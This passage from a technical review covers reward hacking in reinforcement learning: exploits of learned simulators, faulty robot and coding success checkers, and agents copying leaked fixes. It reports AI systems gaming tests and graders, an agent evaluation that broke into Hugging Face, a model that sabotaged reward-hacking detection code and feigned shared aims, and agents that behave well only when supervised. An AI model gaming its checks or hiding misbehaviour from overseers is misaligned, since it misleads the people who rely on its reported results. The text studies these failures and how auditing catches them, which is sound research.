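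A penalty can also be too strong. Singh trained new simulators from scratch on 6 million steps from the physics model, and their predictors disagreed more than those of the released network. With λ unchanged, the penalty outweighed the reward for walking. In one simulator, the policy learned to end its imagined episodes immediately, and their average length fell from 228 steps to 1. Ending the episode had become a hidden reward because it avoided further penalties, as crashing does for a robot penalized at each step. Singh attributes part of the trouble with these simulators to mistakes in training them.

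The method assumes that the networks' predictions differ where they are wrong. If no recording contains a fall, the networks may all predict with high confidence that the robot stays upright, and the penalty for those wrong predictions will be much too small.

### Training the simulator against policies that exploit it

The disagreement penalty keeps the policy near the data. The method that Dann and colleagues proposed in May 2026 instead collects new data where a policy could exploit the simulator. Its aim is to find the simulator that solves

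min over simulators of max over policies π of |J(π) − Ĵ(π)|,

where J(π) is the real return and Ĵ(π) the simulated one. One player looks for the policy whose return the simulator misjudges most, and the other adjusts the simulator to shrink that gap.

Searching all policies for the largest gap is impractical, so Dann and colleagues replace the search with an ordinary reinforcement learning task. A second policy acts in the real environment and receives the simulator's one-step error as its reward. This error is the *Wasserstein distance* between the real and predicted next states, which is roughly how far the predictions would have to move to match reality. A separate network, called the critic, estimates the distance from samples. The second policy learns to reach situations where the simulator is wrong, the simulator trains on the data collected there, and the cycle repeats.

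If V is the highest return that any such error-seeking policy could earn, then

max over π of |J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ γLV,

where L is the most that a policy's expected simulated return can change per unit of distance between two states. With γ = 0.99, L = 10 points per metre and V = 0.5 metres, no policy's return can be wrong by more than 4.95 points. Dann and colleagues call the two problems dual, but the inequality runs in only one direction. An error-seeking policy may spend its time on large errors that have no effect on the reward.

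The bound also assumes that returns change smoothly from state to state. A slight difference in tilt can determine whether a legged robot falls, so L may be so large that the bound is too loose to be of much use. The guarantees for the training procedure assume that the collected data cover every state and action that a relevant policy would visit.

In the first experiments, the initial data contained few examples from difficult regions, such as those involving ground contacts and joint limits. On five control tasks, the method reduced prediction error in these regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum task, error in the difficult regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081 while average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, which is the intended tradeoff. However, the baseline trained only on the initial data, while the new method also collected examples from the difficult regions, so the comparison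 does not show how much the adversarial training itself helped.

The second set was fairer, because both methods collected 1 million steps. The baseline used a policy that sought reward, and the new method used one that sought errors. The researchers then trained fresh policies purely in each learned simulator. Policies trained in the new method's simulators came close to the best possible return on all four tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, controlling a pendulum and reaching with an arm), while those trained in the baseline's failed on three.

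The "real" environment in these experiments was itself a physics simulator, where mistakes did no harm, and none of the four tasks involved walking. The method also can't work from a fixed recording, because the error-seeking policy has to act in the real environment. For a robot like ANYmal D, the method would probably supply the falls missing from the recording, but only by having the robot fall over.

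## Automatic success checks in robot and coding tasks

Real, hand-written and learned environments all need a way to decide whether an attempt succeeded. For tasks that an agent either completes or doesn't, such as putting a computer mouse on its stand or fixing a bug, designers usually write a *success checker*, which is code that inspects the outcome and returns success or failure. In training, this result typically becomes a reward of 1 or 0. Benchmarks publish the share of many attempts that pass as the success rate.

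### Why passing a reference solution is weak evidence

*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names the two ways a robot's checker can be wrong. The checker can pass an attempt that does not satisfy the instruction (a *phantom success*) or fail an attempt that does (a *silent failure*).

Designers usually test a checker on a reference solution, which is a scripted demonstration for a robot task and the original developers' fix for a coding task. If the reference passes, the checker accepts at least one correct solution. A checker that accepts everything would pass this test, and so would one that accepts only an exact copy of the reference. Coding benchmarks often also check that the unmodified code fails. This rules out a checker that accepts everything, but few other faulty checkers. A learned policy may stop halfway or finish the task in a way the designer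 never tried, and testing the reference does not show whether the checker would accept either attempt.

How much a wrong verdict harms training depends on the rewards of the other attempts at the same task. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train language models on several kinds of task at once, with eight attempts at each task. The *advantage* of an attempt is its reward minus the average reward of the other seven. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The table works through three invented cases.

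| Eight attempts at one task | Advantage of an accepted attempt | Advantage of a rejected attempt |
|---|---|---|
| All correct, checker accepts 2 | 0.86 | −0.29 |
| All correct, checker accepts none | – | 0 |
| All wrong, checker accepts 1 | 1 | −0.14 |

In the first case, training discourages six correct solutions. In the second, the model learns nothing. In the third, the update is the largest of the three and reinforces an attempt that the checker wrongly marked as successful, because no other attempt earned a reward. Checker errors of this kind therefore do the most harm on hard tasks, where real successes are rare.

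### How SimAudit looks for checker errors

In November 2026, Song and colleagues published SimAudit, a tool that searches for states where a robot benchmark's checker conflicts with its instruction. It works in four stages, which they call read, guess, stage and review. One example is a RoboTwin task in which a robot has to place a computer mouse on a stand.

To *read* the task, a language-model agent receives the instruction, the checker's code and the scripted demonstration, if there is one. It writes down what the instruction requires, using only the instruction, and then what the checker accepts, using only the code. This keeps the code from influencing how the agent interprets the task. Here the instruction requires the mouse to be on the stand. The checker requires

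√(Δx² + Δy²) ≤ 3 cm, and an open command to both grippers,

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal distances between mouse and stand. It tests neither the height of the mouse nor whether it touches the stand.

The agent then guesses up to four states in which the verdict would be wrong and names the line of code responsible for each. For the mouse, one guess was that the robot could hold it above the stand and never put it down.

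To *stage* a guess, the agent writes a short program that produces the guessed state in the unmodified simulator, using the robot's own movements where possible. In one case, the robot grasped the mouse, carried it over the stand, lifted it and received the command to open its grippers. The checker returned failure before the command and success one physics step later, too soon for the fingers to have moved. The benchmark ends an episode at the first success, so it recorded a success while the gripper still held the mouse 21 centimetres above the stand.

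Finally, a separate model reviews pictures of the scene from several cameras. It is given the instruction and the verdict but never the code. A defect counts only if the pictures clearly show the disagreement and the state could arise under the simulated physics, which rules out cases such as a mouse that the program had teleported into mid-air.

Song and colleagues ran SimAudit on 142 tasks from three benchmarks, RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. The agent proposed 568 cases, and in 183 of them the checker returned the predicted verdict. The reviewer rejected about two-thirds of those. Removing duplicates left 61 defects (40 phantom successes and 21 silent failures) in 49 tasks.

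A model can correctly predict what a checker's code will return without having found a mistake in it, so the cases needed review. Of the 91 RoboTwin cases with the predicted verdict, review ruled out 56. In 37 of these, the verdict depended on states that only teleportation could produce. In the other 19, the pictures contradicted the agent's claim or the checker's verdict was reasonable.

Two human annotators independently confirmed all 61 defects. They also checked 50 of the rejected cases and found no real defects, though up to about 6 per cent of the reviewer's rejections could still be wrong. Nobody knows how many defects the agent never proposed, so 61 is a minimum. The search cost $0.78 and took 18 minutes per task, so a designer could run it more than once.

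### Five causes and three repair rules

Song and colleagues assign each defect one main cause.

| Cause | Example | Phantom successes | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | A bottle counts as shaken once the robot has lifted it | 17 | 0 |
| Unstated requirement | A digit 8 fails after a half turn, although it looks the same | 0 | 15 |
| Indirect signal | A command to open the gripper counts as letting go | 10 | 6 |
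| Loose geometry | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it | 10 | 0 |
| Verdict too early | A stack of blocks counts as built while it is toppling | 3 | 0 |

RoboTwin treats a gripper as open if its last command was above 0.8, on a scale where higher means wider. Because this signal is indirect, the check can wrongly pass or wrongly fail an attempt. For example, a cup can be standing on its coaster with the arm already gone, and the attempt still fails because the last command was 0.7.

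The benchmarks differ too much for a single correction to work on all published scores. RoboCasa365 had 17 phantom successes and 1 silent failure, RoboDojo had 3 phantom successes and 9 silent failures, and RoboTwin had 20 and 11.

Some phantom successes are less serious than they look. In ten of the RoboTwin defects, the check records a success while the robot is still holding the object. When Song and colleagues let those ten episodes continue with the open command in force, the object ended up in the right place every time. A policy that would have let go is therefore credited only slightly early, but the recording looks the same for a policy that would have held on and should get no credit. The difference matters more in training, because if the reward arrives with the open command and the episode ends there, nothing in the task teaches the robot to let go.

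Three rules guided the repairs:

- Measure the physical state. The repaired checker counts an object as released when the gripper's fingers no longer exert any force on it.
- Match the conditions to the instruction. The repair adds whatever the instruction requires and the checker left out, and removes whatever the checker required and the instruction does not mention.
- Require success to last. The conditions have to hold for one second before the checker returns success.

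The repaired checker rejects the mouse in mid-air because the fingers are still pressing on it. If the fingers let go, the mouse would fall 21 centimetres in about 0.2 seconds, so after a full second the checker would be testing the position where it landed. To test the repairs, Song and colleagues confirmed that 1,233 scripted demonstrations still passed, and they kept the 61 faulty states as permanent tests.

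They then scored the same episodes of published robot policies with both checkers.

| Policy | Benchmark | Original success rate (%) | Repaired success rate (%) | Verdicts changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | RoboTwin 2.0 | 93.1 | 90.0 | 3.1 |
| Evo-1 | RoboTwin 2.0 | 68.3 | 65.5 | 5.2 |
| π0.5 | RoboTwin 2.0 | 46.2 | 42.3 | 5.6 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | RoboCasa365 | 38.2 | 34.8 | 6.1 |
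| VPP | RoboDojo | 30.0 | 39.1 | 9.1 |

The 9.1 per cent for VPP is the highest figure in the study, but it is 10 episodes out of 110, on 11 tasks that the audit had already found to be faulty. The RoboCasa365 runs also covered only faulty tasks. The RoboTwin runs covered all 50 tasks, with a highest figure of 5.6 per cent. The repairs did not change the ranking of the policies on any of the three benchmarks.

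Average success rates don't show what happens on a single task. In RoboTwin's bell-clicking task, the original checker accepted contacts that the simulator reported even when there was a gap between the robot and the bell. With the repaired checker, X-VLA's success rate fell from 95 to 20 per cent, π0.5's fell to zero, and LingBot-VA's did not change. Training a policy on this task alone with the original checker would have rewarded it mostly for stopping short of the bell.

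### Hidden tests in coding tasks

Coding benchmarks check solutions by running software tests. SWE-bench, which set the pattern, takes resolved issues from GitHub, a website where developers share code and report bugs. The model receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must write a change to the code, called a *patch*, without seeing the tests. A patch passes only if the tests that failed before the fix now succeed and the tests that succeeded before still do.

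The developers who fixed the issue usually wrote the tests to check their own change, and they didn't need the tests to accept every other valid fix. A model that solves the problem differently can fail for reasons that nobody could have known from reading the issue.

OpenAI measured this problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that it had released in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each candidate task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent, or 82 tasks:

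- In 35.5 per cent the tests were too narrow and enforced details of one particular solution. One test imported a function by a name that the issue never mentions, so a working fix with a different name failed at once.
- In 18.8 per cent the tests were too wide and checked things that the task description left out. One came from a fix for three separate issues, but the description covered only one of them.
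- The remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4 per cent fault rate does not apply to the whole set. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4 per cent of the 500, which is a lower bound because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, but the model's reasoning included information about it from the project's release notes. So a task with unfair tests can measure memory, because a model that was trained on the fix can reproduce the name the tests require.

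OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks, then audited it too. In the audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 tasks broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark). In a parallel review, five engineers looked at each task and judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

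The two reviews disagreed most about tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, while the agents named it in 4.1 per cent. Failed runs are unlikely to reveal this fault, because it makes bad patches pass.

### Repairing SWE-bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Most of the faults were kinds that make correct work fail. In 141 tasks the tests required something the instruction did not state, in 15 the tests contradicted the instruction, and in 247 the fault lay in the grading scripts or the software environment. Another 56 were too easy, either because the tests left part of the job unchecked or because the instruction gave away the solution. One of these tasks was to add a cache, which stores data for quick reuse, but a cache that never stored or returned anything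 would have passed.

The 480 tasks are 66 per cent of the benchmark, but that is not the share of tasks with wrong verdicts. In 223 of them, the team changed only grading files, for example to run just the relevant tests instead of all the project's tests.

The repair procedure tested each corrected instruction with an independent solution, a check that a reference solution cannot provide. After one engineer corrected an instruction, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, wrote a solution from the new text alone. The team added the correction to the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This check covers only one more solution per task. The team never rewrote a hidden test to fit an instruction, and discarded a task if its tests were at fault.

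Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4 per cent of the 642 remaining tasks. This score may be slightly inflated, because the team found some of the faults by examining runs in which Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 had failed. The clearer instructions also make some tasks easier. Even so, the score is high enough that few of these tasks can still have faults that make correct work fail.

### Solutions left within reach

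A checker can return the right verdict and still reward the wrong behavior. If an agent finds the developers' own fix and copies it, the patch resolves the issue, so the verdict is correct. But the designers meant to reward working out a fix, and they assumed without stating it that the agent couldn't access the existing one. The mistake is in how the environment defines what the agent can observe.

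That assumption often failed because of *version control*, the system that stores every past state of a project's code. To build a task, designers copy the project and set it back to a date before the fix, but the copy can still contain the later history, including the fix. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) traces one such leak in SWE-bench Multilingual to code that removed the later history from Python projects but not from those in other languages. After its researchers removed the remaining later history, none of eight models scored higher on the 300 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 percentage points.

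*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) made the same comparison on SWE-bench Pro, with otherwise identical files. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 57.45 to 50.58 per cent, while GPT-5.4 lost 3.32 points and Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.66. These losses are modest, but the agents had come across the fix during ordinary exploration. When models were instructed to inspect the history, the leak had a much larger effect, raising one Qwen model's score by 21 per cent.

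In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) examined what agents do once designers have cleaned the history. They ran three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual and on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks, with and without internet access. Half of the runs used the standard instructions, and the other half also asked the agent to build the solution independently, without looking up or recalling the original fix. Three language models then read the record of each run and voted on whether the agent had tried a shortcut. The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on SWE-bench Multilingual.

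| Instructions | Internet | Runs that solved the task (%) | Runs with a shortcut attempt (%) | Runs that solved it with a shortcut's help (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | On | 89.6 | 90.1 | 72.1 |
| Standard | Off | 76.9 | 91.0 | 26.3 |
| Independent work | On | 76.9 | 13.8 | 5.7 |
| Independent work | Off | 79.0 | 13.2 | 6.6 |

Blocking internet access made shortcuts less useful but did not reduce how often the model attempted them. Asking the model to work independently nearly eliminated the attempts. The other two models showed the same pattern. Across all three, 55.5 to 90.1 per cent of runs with standard instructions and internet access included an attempt.

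The table also shows that the share of runs with a shortcut overstates how much a score is inflated. A shortcut helped in 72.1 per cent of runs, but the success rate fell by only 12.7 points when the agent worked independently, evidently because the model could solve most of those tasks anyway. Dan and colleagues found something similar when a leading model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those 351 tasks.

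Researchers disagree about what counts as a shortcut. Ludwig and colleagues include code that a model writes from its memory of the original project, which explains how shortcuts could succeed with the internet off and the history cleaned. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) treats recall as honest work because the model already has the knowledge when the run begins. The judges are also imperfect. Human annotators agreed with them on 87.8 per cent of attempts, in a check that covered only one of the three models.

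Gui gave nine models 20 hard tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, three large open-source projects. The models could read the code but not change it, they had no internet access, and Gui had removed all later history from their copies of the projects. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, first in the project's history and then elsewhere on the machine. Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, with one flagged case that Gui regards as ordinary engineering. No model searched for the answer on two of the tasks, correcting an email address and adding a file type to a list.

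Gui concludes that the models learned to search for answers in training environments that leaked them, but the experiment did not test this. Many programmers also look for an existing fix when they are stuck. In Ludwig and colleagues' study, adding one instruction had a large effect, which suggests that some models search because their instructions don't forbid it. A proper test would compare two copies of one model, one trained on tasks with the leaks and the other on the same tasks without them.

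### Faulty checks during training

While Zhang and colleagues were training their models, agents recovered finished code from version histories, build files and installed copies of the projects they were meant to extend. In one early run, this happened in 12.33 per cent of all attempts at CodeWorld tasks, which require an agent to add a complete feature to a project, and in 42.84 per cent of the attempts that earned a reward.

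Copying was thus about three and a half times as common among rewarded attempts as among all attempts, so each update favoured it. This effect should be strong in CodeWorld because its tasks are hard. In an initial screening, 2,566 of its 3,104 usable tasks had no success in eight tries. Zhang and colleagues removed the leaks they found and protected the test files against changes.

The same project had a different fault in its simulated office work, where part of the reward came from a language model's judgement, which was too lenient about failed actions. At step 93 of training, one attempt earned the full reward although the software had rejected 90 badly formed commands over its 144 turns. Two steps later, all 256 attempts in the batch contained such errors, and the rewards collapsed soon afterwards.

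Zhang and colleagues needed three repairs to stop this. They first went back to an earlier version of the model and subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each badly formed command, but training deteriorated again by step 146. They then also shortened the attempts, but training collapsed at step 187. Finally, they ended each attempt at its first badly formed command and gave it no reward, and training stayed stable up to step 270. Because they kept the earlier repairs each time, the sequence does not show whether the last would have been enough by itself.

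### What models learn besides the exploit

An agent that earns its reward through a faulty check may learn to pay attention to the check itself. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a coding agent that decided whether to keep its changes to a test file based on what it expected the grader to do with the file, when it should have considered what the software needed. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

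Neither case shows that training on faulty checks caused the behaviour. The most direct evidence on that comes from Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers began with a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. They taught it ways to cheat, through invented documents or its instructions, and then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were exploitable.

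The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12 per cent of runs. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but it still behaved badly when it worked as an agent.

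When the researchers prevented the model from cheating, the wider effects did not appear, so coding practice alone did not cause them. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the bad behaviour largely failed to spread. The spread therefore seems to depend on both the exploit and whether the training instructions allow it.

The effect was easier to produce than it would be in ordinary training because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose environments where cheating worked. The exploits also made broken code pass as correct, whereas an agent that copies a leaked fix submits working code, often without having been told not to look at the fix. The study does not show that training on leaked solutions would have the same wider effects.

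## Finding holes by testing and auditing the environment

Most of the holes described so far were discovered because a trained policy had already used them. Designers can also look for holes themselves, ideally before training. The easiest tests need only the environment's code, while others need a second measure of success, a search algorithm, or a language model that can look for holes in a set of rules again after every fix.

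### Scripted policies and invariants

Suppose the robot arm has eight parts to move into the bin and earns one point whenever a part lands there. Before training, the designer can write a few *scripted policies*, short programs that choose actions by a fixed rule, and record what each should score.

| Script | Behaviour | Expected score | Likely cause of a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Sends no motor commands | 0 | Parts start in the bin or fall into it |
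| Random | Picks motor commands at random | Close to 0 | Faulty contacts throw parts about |
| Greedy | Drops the nearest part into the bin, then the next | At most 8 | The code counts some parts twice |
| Deliberately bad | Fills the bin, tips it out and fills it again | No more than the greedy script | The reward has a hole |

The deliberately bad script scores 16 under this reward, twice as much as a perfect greedy script. The reward ranks these two policies the wrong way round, which is enough to make it hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. Nobody has trained anything yet, so the learning algorithm can't be the cause.

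Scripts work better alongside *invariants*, conditions that should hold at every step whatever the policy does. A short list for this simulator might be:

- The parts on the table, in the gripper, in the bin and on the floor add up to eight.
- No two solid bodies overlap by more than 1 millimetre.
- The total energy of the arm and the parts rises by no more than the work the motors did in that step.
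- No part moves faster than 5 metres per second, which is more than this arm or a fall from the table could produce.
- Every position, velocity and force is a finite number.
- The rewards so far add up to the number of parts now in the bin.

The reward invariant catches the bin-tipping script as soon as one part falls out, long before the score looks odd. The overlap limit would probably have flagged the hide-and-seek ramps as they passed through the wall. SimuGuard's test for unexplained jumps in velocity is a more refined check of the same kind. SimAudit checks for conflicts between an instruction and a verdict.

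Physics engines always make small errors, so most invariants need a tolerance, but a tolerance can hide a fault that accumulates. The faulty spring update described earlier adds 0.01 per cent to the energy in each 1-millisecond step. Every step would pass a check that allows 0.1 per cent, even though the energy grows by about 11 per cent every second. The designer should therefore also check the total change over a whole episode.

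Scripted tests cover only what the designer has thought of, and random actions rarely complete a long exploit. If an exploit takes ten particular actions in a row and there are four to choose from each time, a random attempt succeeds about once in a million. Invariants are less limited because the designer can leave them on during training, where they also check behaviour that nobody imagined.

### A performance measure the agent never sees

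A policy can defeat the intended objective without breaking any invariant. To detect this, the designer needs a second measure of success that training doesn't use. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea in a set of small test worlds, each a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells. The agent receives the reward, while a *performance function*, hidden from the agent, measures what the designers wanted.

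The researchers trained two standard algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. In these four worlds, both algorithms earned high rewards but performed badly.

| World | Reward | Hidden performance | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | 3 for entering an arrow tile in the arrow's direction | Clockwise progress round the track | To move back and forth over one arrow |
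| Tomato watering | Number of tomatoes that look watered | Number that are watered | To put a bucket over their heads, which makes every tomato look watered |
| Side effects | Reaching a goal quickly | The reward, minus 5 or 10 for leaving a box stuck | To leave the box stuck |
| Absent supervisor | Reaching a goal quickly, minus 30 for a shortcut if a supervisor is present | The same, but always minus 30 for the shortcut | To take the shortcut when unsupervised |

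In the boat race, moving back and forth earns the same reward per step as completing laps, so the reward curve doesn't show which one the boat is doing. The hidden measure does, because moving back and forth makes no net progress.

The absent supervisor world also shows how testing can fail, because an agent that can tell when it is being checked may behave well only then. Some diesel cars did this, lowering their emissions only when their software detected a test. A hidden measure is therefore informative only if the agent can't tell test episodes from ordinary ones.

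In a gridworld, the designers can write a function that computes exactly what they want. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that in real tasks this function exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for. In practice, the measure hidden from the agent is usually a second proxy that is too expensive to use in training, such as having a person inspect the parts for damage after every thousandth episode. This helps as long as the proxy's mistakes differ from those of the reward. But if the designer trains 100 policies and keeps the one with the best inspection result, the designer is selecting for the inspection's errors as well, and they will inflate the chosen policy's score.

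### Searching for failures

*Adaptive stress testing* uses a search algorithm to find failures instead of relying on the designer to imagine them. It treats the search as a separate decision process, so designers can use reinforcement learning to carry it out. The *Tutorial* for a software package that implements the method uses the example of a simulated car and a pedestrian crossing its path.

The car's controller stays fixed, while the searcher sets the values that the simulator would otherwise choose at random. In this case, those are six numbers for each pedestrian every 0.1 seconds. Two set the pedestrian's acceleration, and four set the noise in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The package only needs to be able to reset the simulation, supply these numbers and check whether a crash occurred, so it can work without access to the simulator's internal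 workings.

The reward has three cases:

- A step with a crash earns 0 and ends the search episode.
- Reaching the time limit without a crash earns −100,000, minus another 10,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian.
- Any other step earns −log(1 + M), where M measures how far the chosen accelerations and noise are from their average, relative to their usual spread.

The large penalty makes any crash score higher than no crash, and the distance term guides early attempts towards a near miss. The last case steers the searcher towards crashes that need only ordinary behaviour. Without it, the searcher could make a pedestrian run into the car's path or overwhelm the sensors with noise, and no controller could avoid those crashes. Engineers should also fix likely failures first, because they cause the most accidents.

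The probability of a series of independent events is a product, and taking logarithms turns it into a sum, so it can be built into a return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode. For normally distributed noise, the exact penalty for a step would be M²/2, apart from a constant. The tutorial uses log(1 + M) instead, which can rank a less likely crash above a more likely one. For example, it gives a smaller total penalty to a crash that needs a single step of noise at six standard deviations than to one that needs ten steps at one standard deviation, even though the ten-step crash is more likely.

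| Crash | Exact penalty | Penalty with log(1 + M) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 1 standard deviation | 5 | 6.9 |
| One step at 6 standard deviations | 18 | 1.9 |

The crash with mild noise is about 440,000 times (e¹³) as likely as the other crash, but the searcher would get a higher reward for the less likely one. The testing tool's reward is therefore also a proxy, and a designer should check it as carefully as the reward under test.

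Another way to keep the search realistic is to state which conditions are allowed. *Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that has to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. If that vehicle may drive backwards on a motorway, a crash is trivial to find and engineers learn nothing from it. The paper's adversary controls the other road users and must obey a ranked list of constraints. If it breaks none, its reward is the margin by which the tested car violates its specification. If it breaks one, it receives a penalty that depends on that constraint's rank, so it can't gain by breaking an important constraint to satisfy several minor ones.

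The adversary is also a policy that reacts to the tested car, instead of a fixed recording of one crash. Under stated conditions, it still causes a violation after small changes to the starting positions or the car's dynamics. Engineers could therefore reuse it as a quick test after each software change, when a full search would take too long.

The Interconnects blog post *Using RL's exploitation to debug* argues for using reinforcement learning (RL) as a debugger. RL tends to exploit flaws in its environment, which causes problems when training a robot but helps when looking for the robot's weaknesses. In the post's example, a robot moves objects from a pile to a conveyor belt, while an adversary chooses the objects and the belt speed. The adversary's reward can be the negative of the robot's reward.

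The post reports no results, but it mentions companies that were already using the idea and had not agreed to public discussion of it. It also acknowledges that setting up a realistic range of objects would take a lot of work, and that finding an object the robot can't pick up at all is not interesting. A reader commented that covering rare but realistic cases may help a robot more than finding the hardest ones.

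The minus sign finds weaknesses in a controller, but it is no use for finding holes in the reward. A robot that tips out its bin scores well, so an adversary with the opposite reward would avoid situations that lead to tipping. To look for holes, the designer can train a policy to maximise

J(π) − H(π),

where J is the return under the written reward and H is the hidden measure, on the same scale. If H counts the parts in the bin at the end, the greedy script earns 8 − 8 = 0 and the bin-tipping script earns 16 − 8 = 8, so training is drawn towards the hole. Dann and colleagues' error-seeking policy applies similar reasoning to learned simulators. The search can find only holes that H detects, however. If both measures ignore damage, a policy that smashes every part earns nothing extra.

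### Planting exploits to catch their use

An exploit is much easier to detect if the designer put it there. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, May 2026) added known exploits to 21 text games and automatically recorded whenever a language model used one. A layer of software between the model and the game gave the model access to a simulated file system. Every action passed through this layer, so no person or other model had to judge the transcripts.

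They planted four kinds of exploit. In games with a solution to discover, a file contained the answer. Some single-player games had a bug in code that the model could read. Their version of Wordle, for example, padded guesses that were too short with letters from the secret word. In two-player games, one file revealed the opponent's instructions and another let the model add text to what the opponent saw.

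Roth and colleagues tested 12 models, each in five series of three games per environment. The *hack rate* is the share of series in which a model used a planted exploit at least once.

| Planted exploit | Average hack rate (%) | Lowest and highest model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the answer | 12.7 | 0 and 56.3 |
| Using a bug in the game | 34.8 | 8 and 50 |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5 | 0 and 60 |
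| Adding text to the opponent's view | 3.8 | 0 and 31.4 |

How often a model used one exploit was a poor guide to how often it used another. GPT-5.4 never read the answer file but used a bug in 28 per cent of series. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60 per cent but tampered with the opponent's view in only 5.7 per cent. Testing a model with a single planted exploit could therefore be badly misleading.

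In further experiments with five models, the hack rate generally rose as the games became harder, for instance when Wordle allowed two guesses instead of six. An explicit ban on hacking lowered the rate but did not eliminate hacking. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning made little difference, and two models hacked less under that pressure. When a model played ten games in a row with memory of the earlier ones, it almost always used the exploit again after using it once.

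The automatic record shows what a model did but not why. The instructions mentioned the file system and did not forbid opening files, so a model that was only looking around could trigger the flag. Roth and colleagues argue that repeated use and the models' written reasoning point to deliberate exploitation, but they accept that some cases remain unclear. Their method also assumes that the original game has no holes, since the software can detect only planted exploits.

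Planted exploits can help measure how well an audit finds unknown holes. Suppose a designer plants ten holes, and a search finds eight of them along with 12 that nobody planted. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the search has found about 80 per cent of the unplanted holes, which suggests that there are about 15 in total and three are still hidden. That assumption is doubtful because designers tend to plant the kinds of holes they already know about. Roth and colleagues also found that models used some bugs much more often than others of the same type.

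### Finding and patching in a loop

Auditors can also repair each hole they find and then search again. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, did this in 72 simulated regulatory environments, which they call SocioHack. They based 32 on real rules that regulators or other institutions had later amended to try to close loopholes, and they removed those amendments. Another 20 contained invented rules with planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved the same invented rules into fictional worlds.

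In each round, a language model (Qwen3-30B-A3B) read the rules, the scoring system and all patches so far, and wrote several plans. The researchers did not ask it to look for loopholes. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated each plan into actions from a fixed list, worked out their effects and computed a score. Plans that violated a patch received no reward, and the rest were rewarded according to their rank within the group, with a bonus for beating the best score so far. The researchers trained the first model on these rewards, wrote a patch for each successful exploit and added it to the next round's instructions.

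Gemini compared each exploit with the real or planted amendments and decided whether it used the weakness that an amendment closes. Two people checked 100 of these comparisons and agreed with each other on 83. A third person settled the other 17, and Gemini's verdicts matched the final human ones in 93 of the 100 cases. This is good support for the matching, though the same model also ran the simulation. The table gives the share of known amendments that each search method matched at least once.

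| Method | Real rules (%) | Invented rules (%) | Fictional worlds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many plans at once, no patches | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with patches | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

Reinforcement learning helped most on the real rules, where about 91 per cent of the exploits the trained model found matched a known amendment. Asking the untrained model for many plans already gave a match rate of 53.8 per cent, so the model had much of the knowledge before training. This simpler method did better than reinforcement learning on the fictional worlds.

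The count also depends on how broad a plan is. In an airline environment, the model proposed buying a connecting ticket and leaving at the stopover, carrying only hand luggage and keeping frequent-flyer accounts separate. This one plan matched nine of the ten known amendments. Liu and colleagues warn that the judge may give too much credit to broad plans. Exploits that match no amendment are even harder to interpret, because they could be new loopholes or mistakes.

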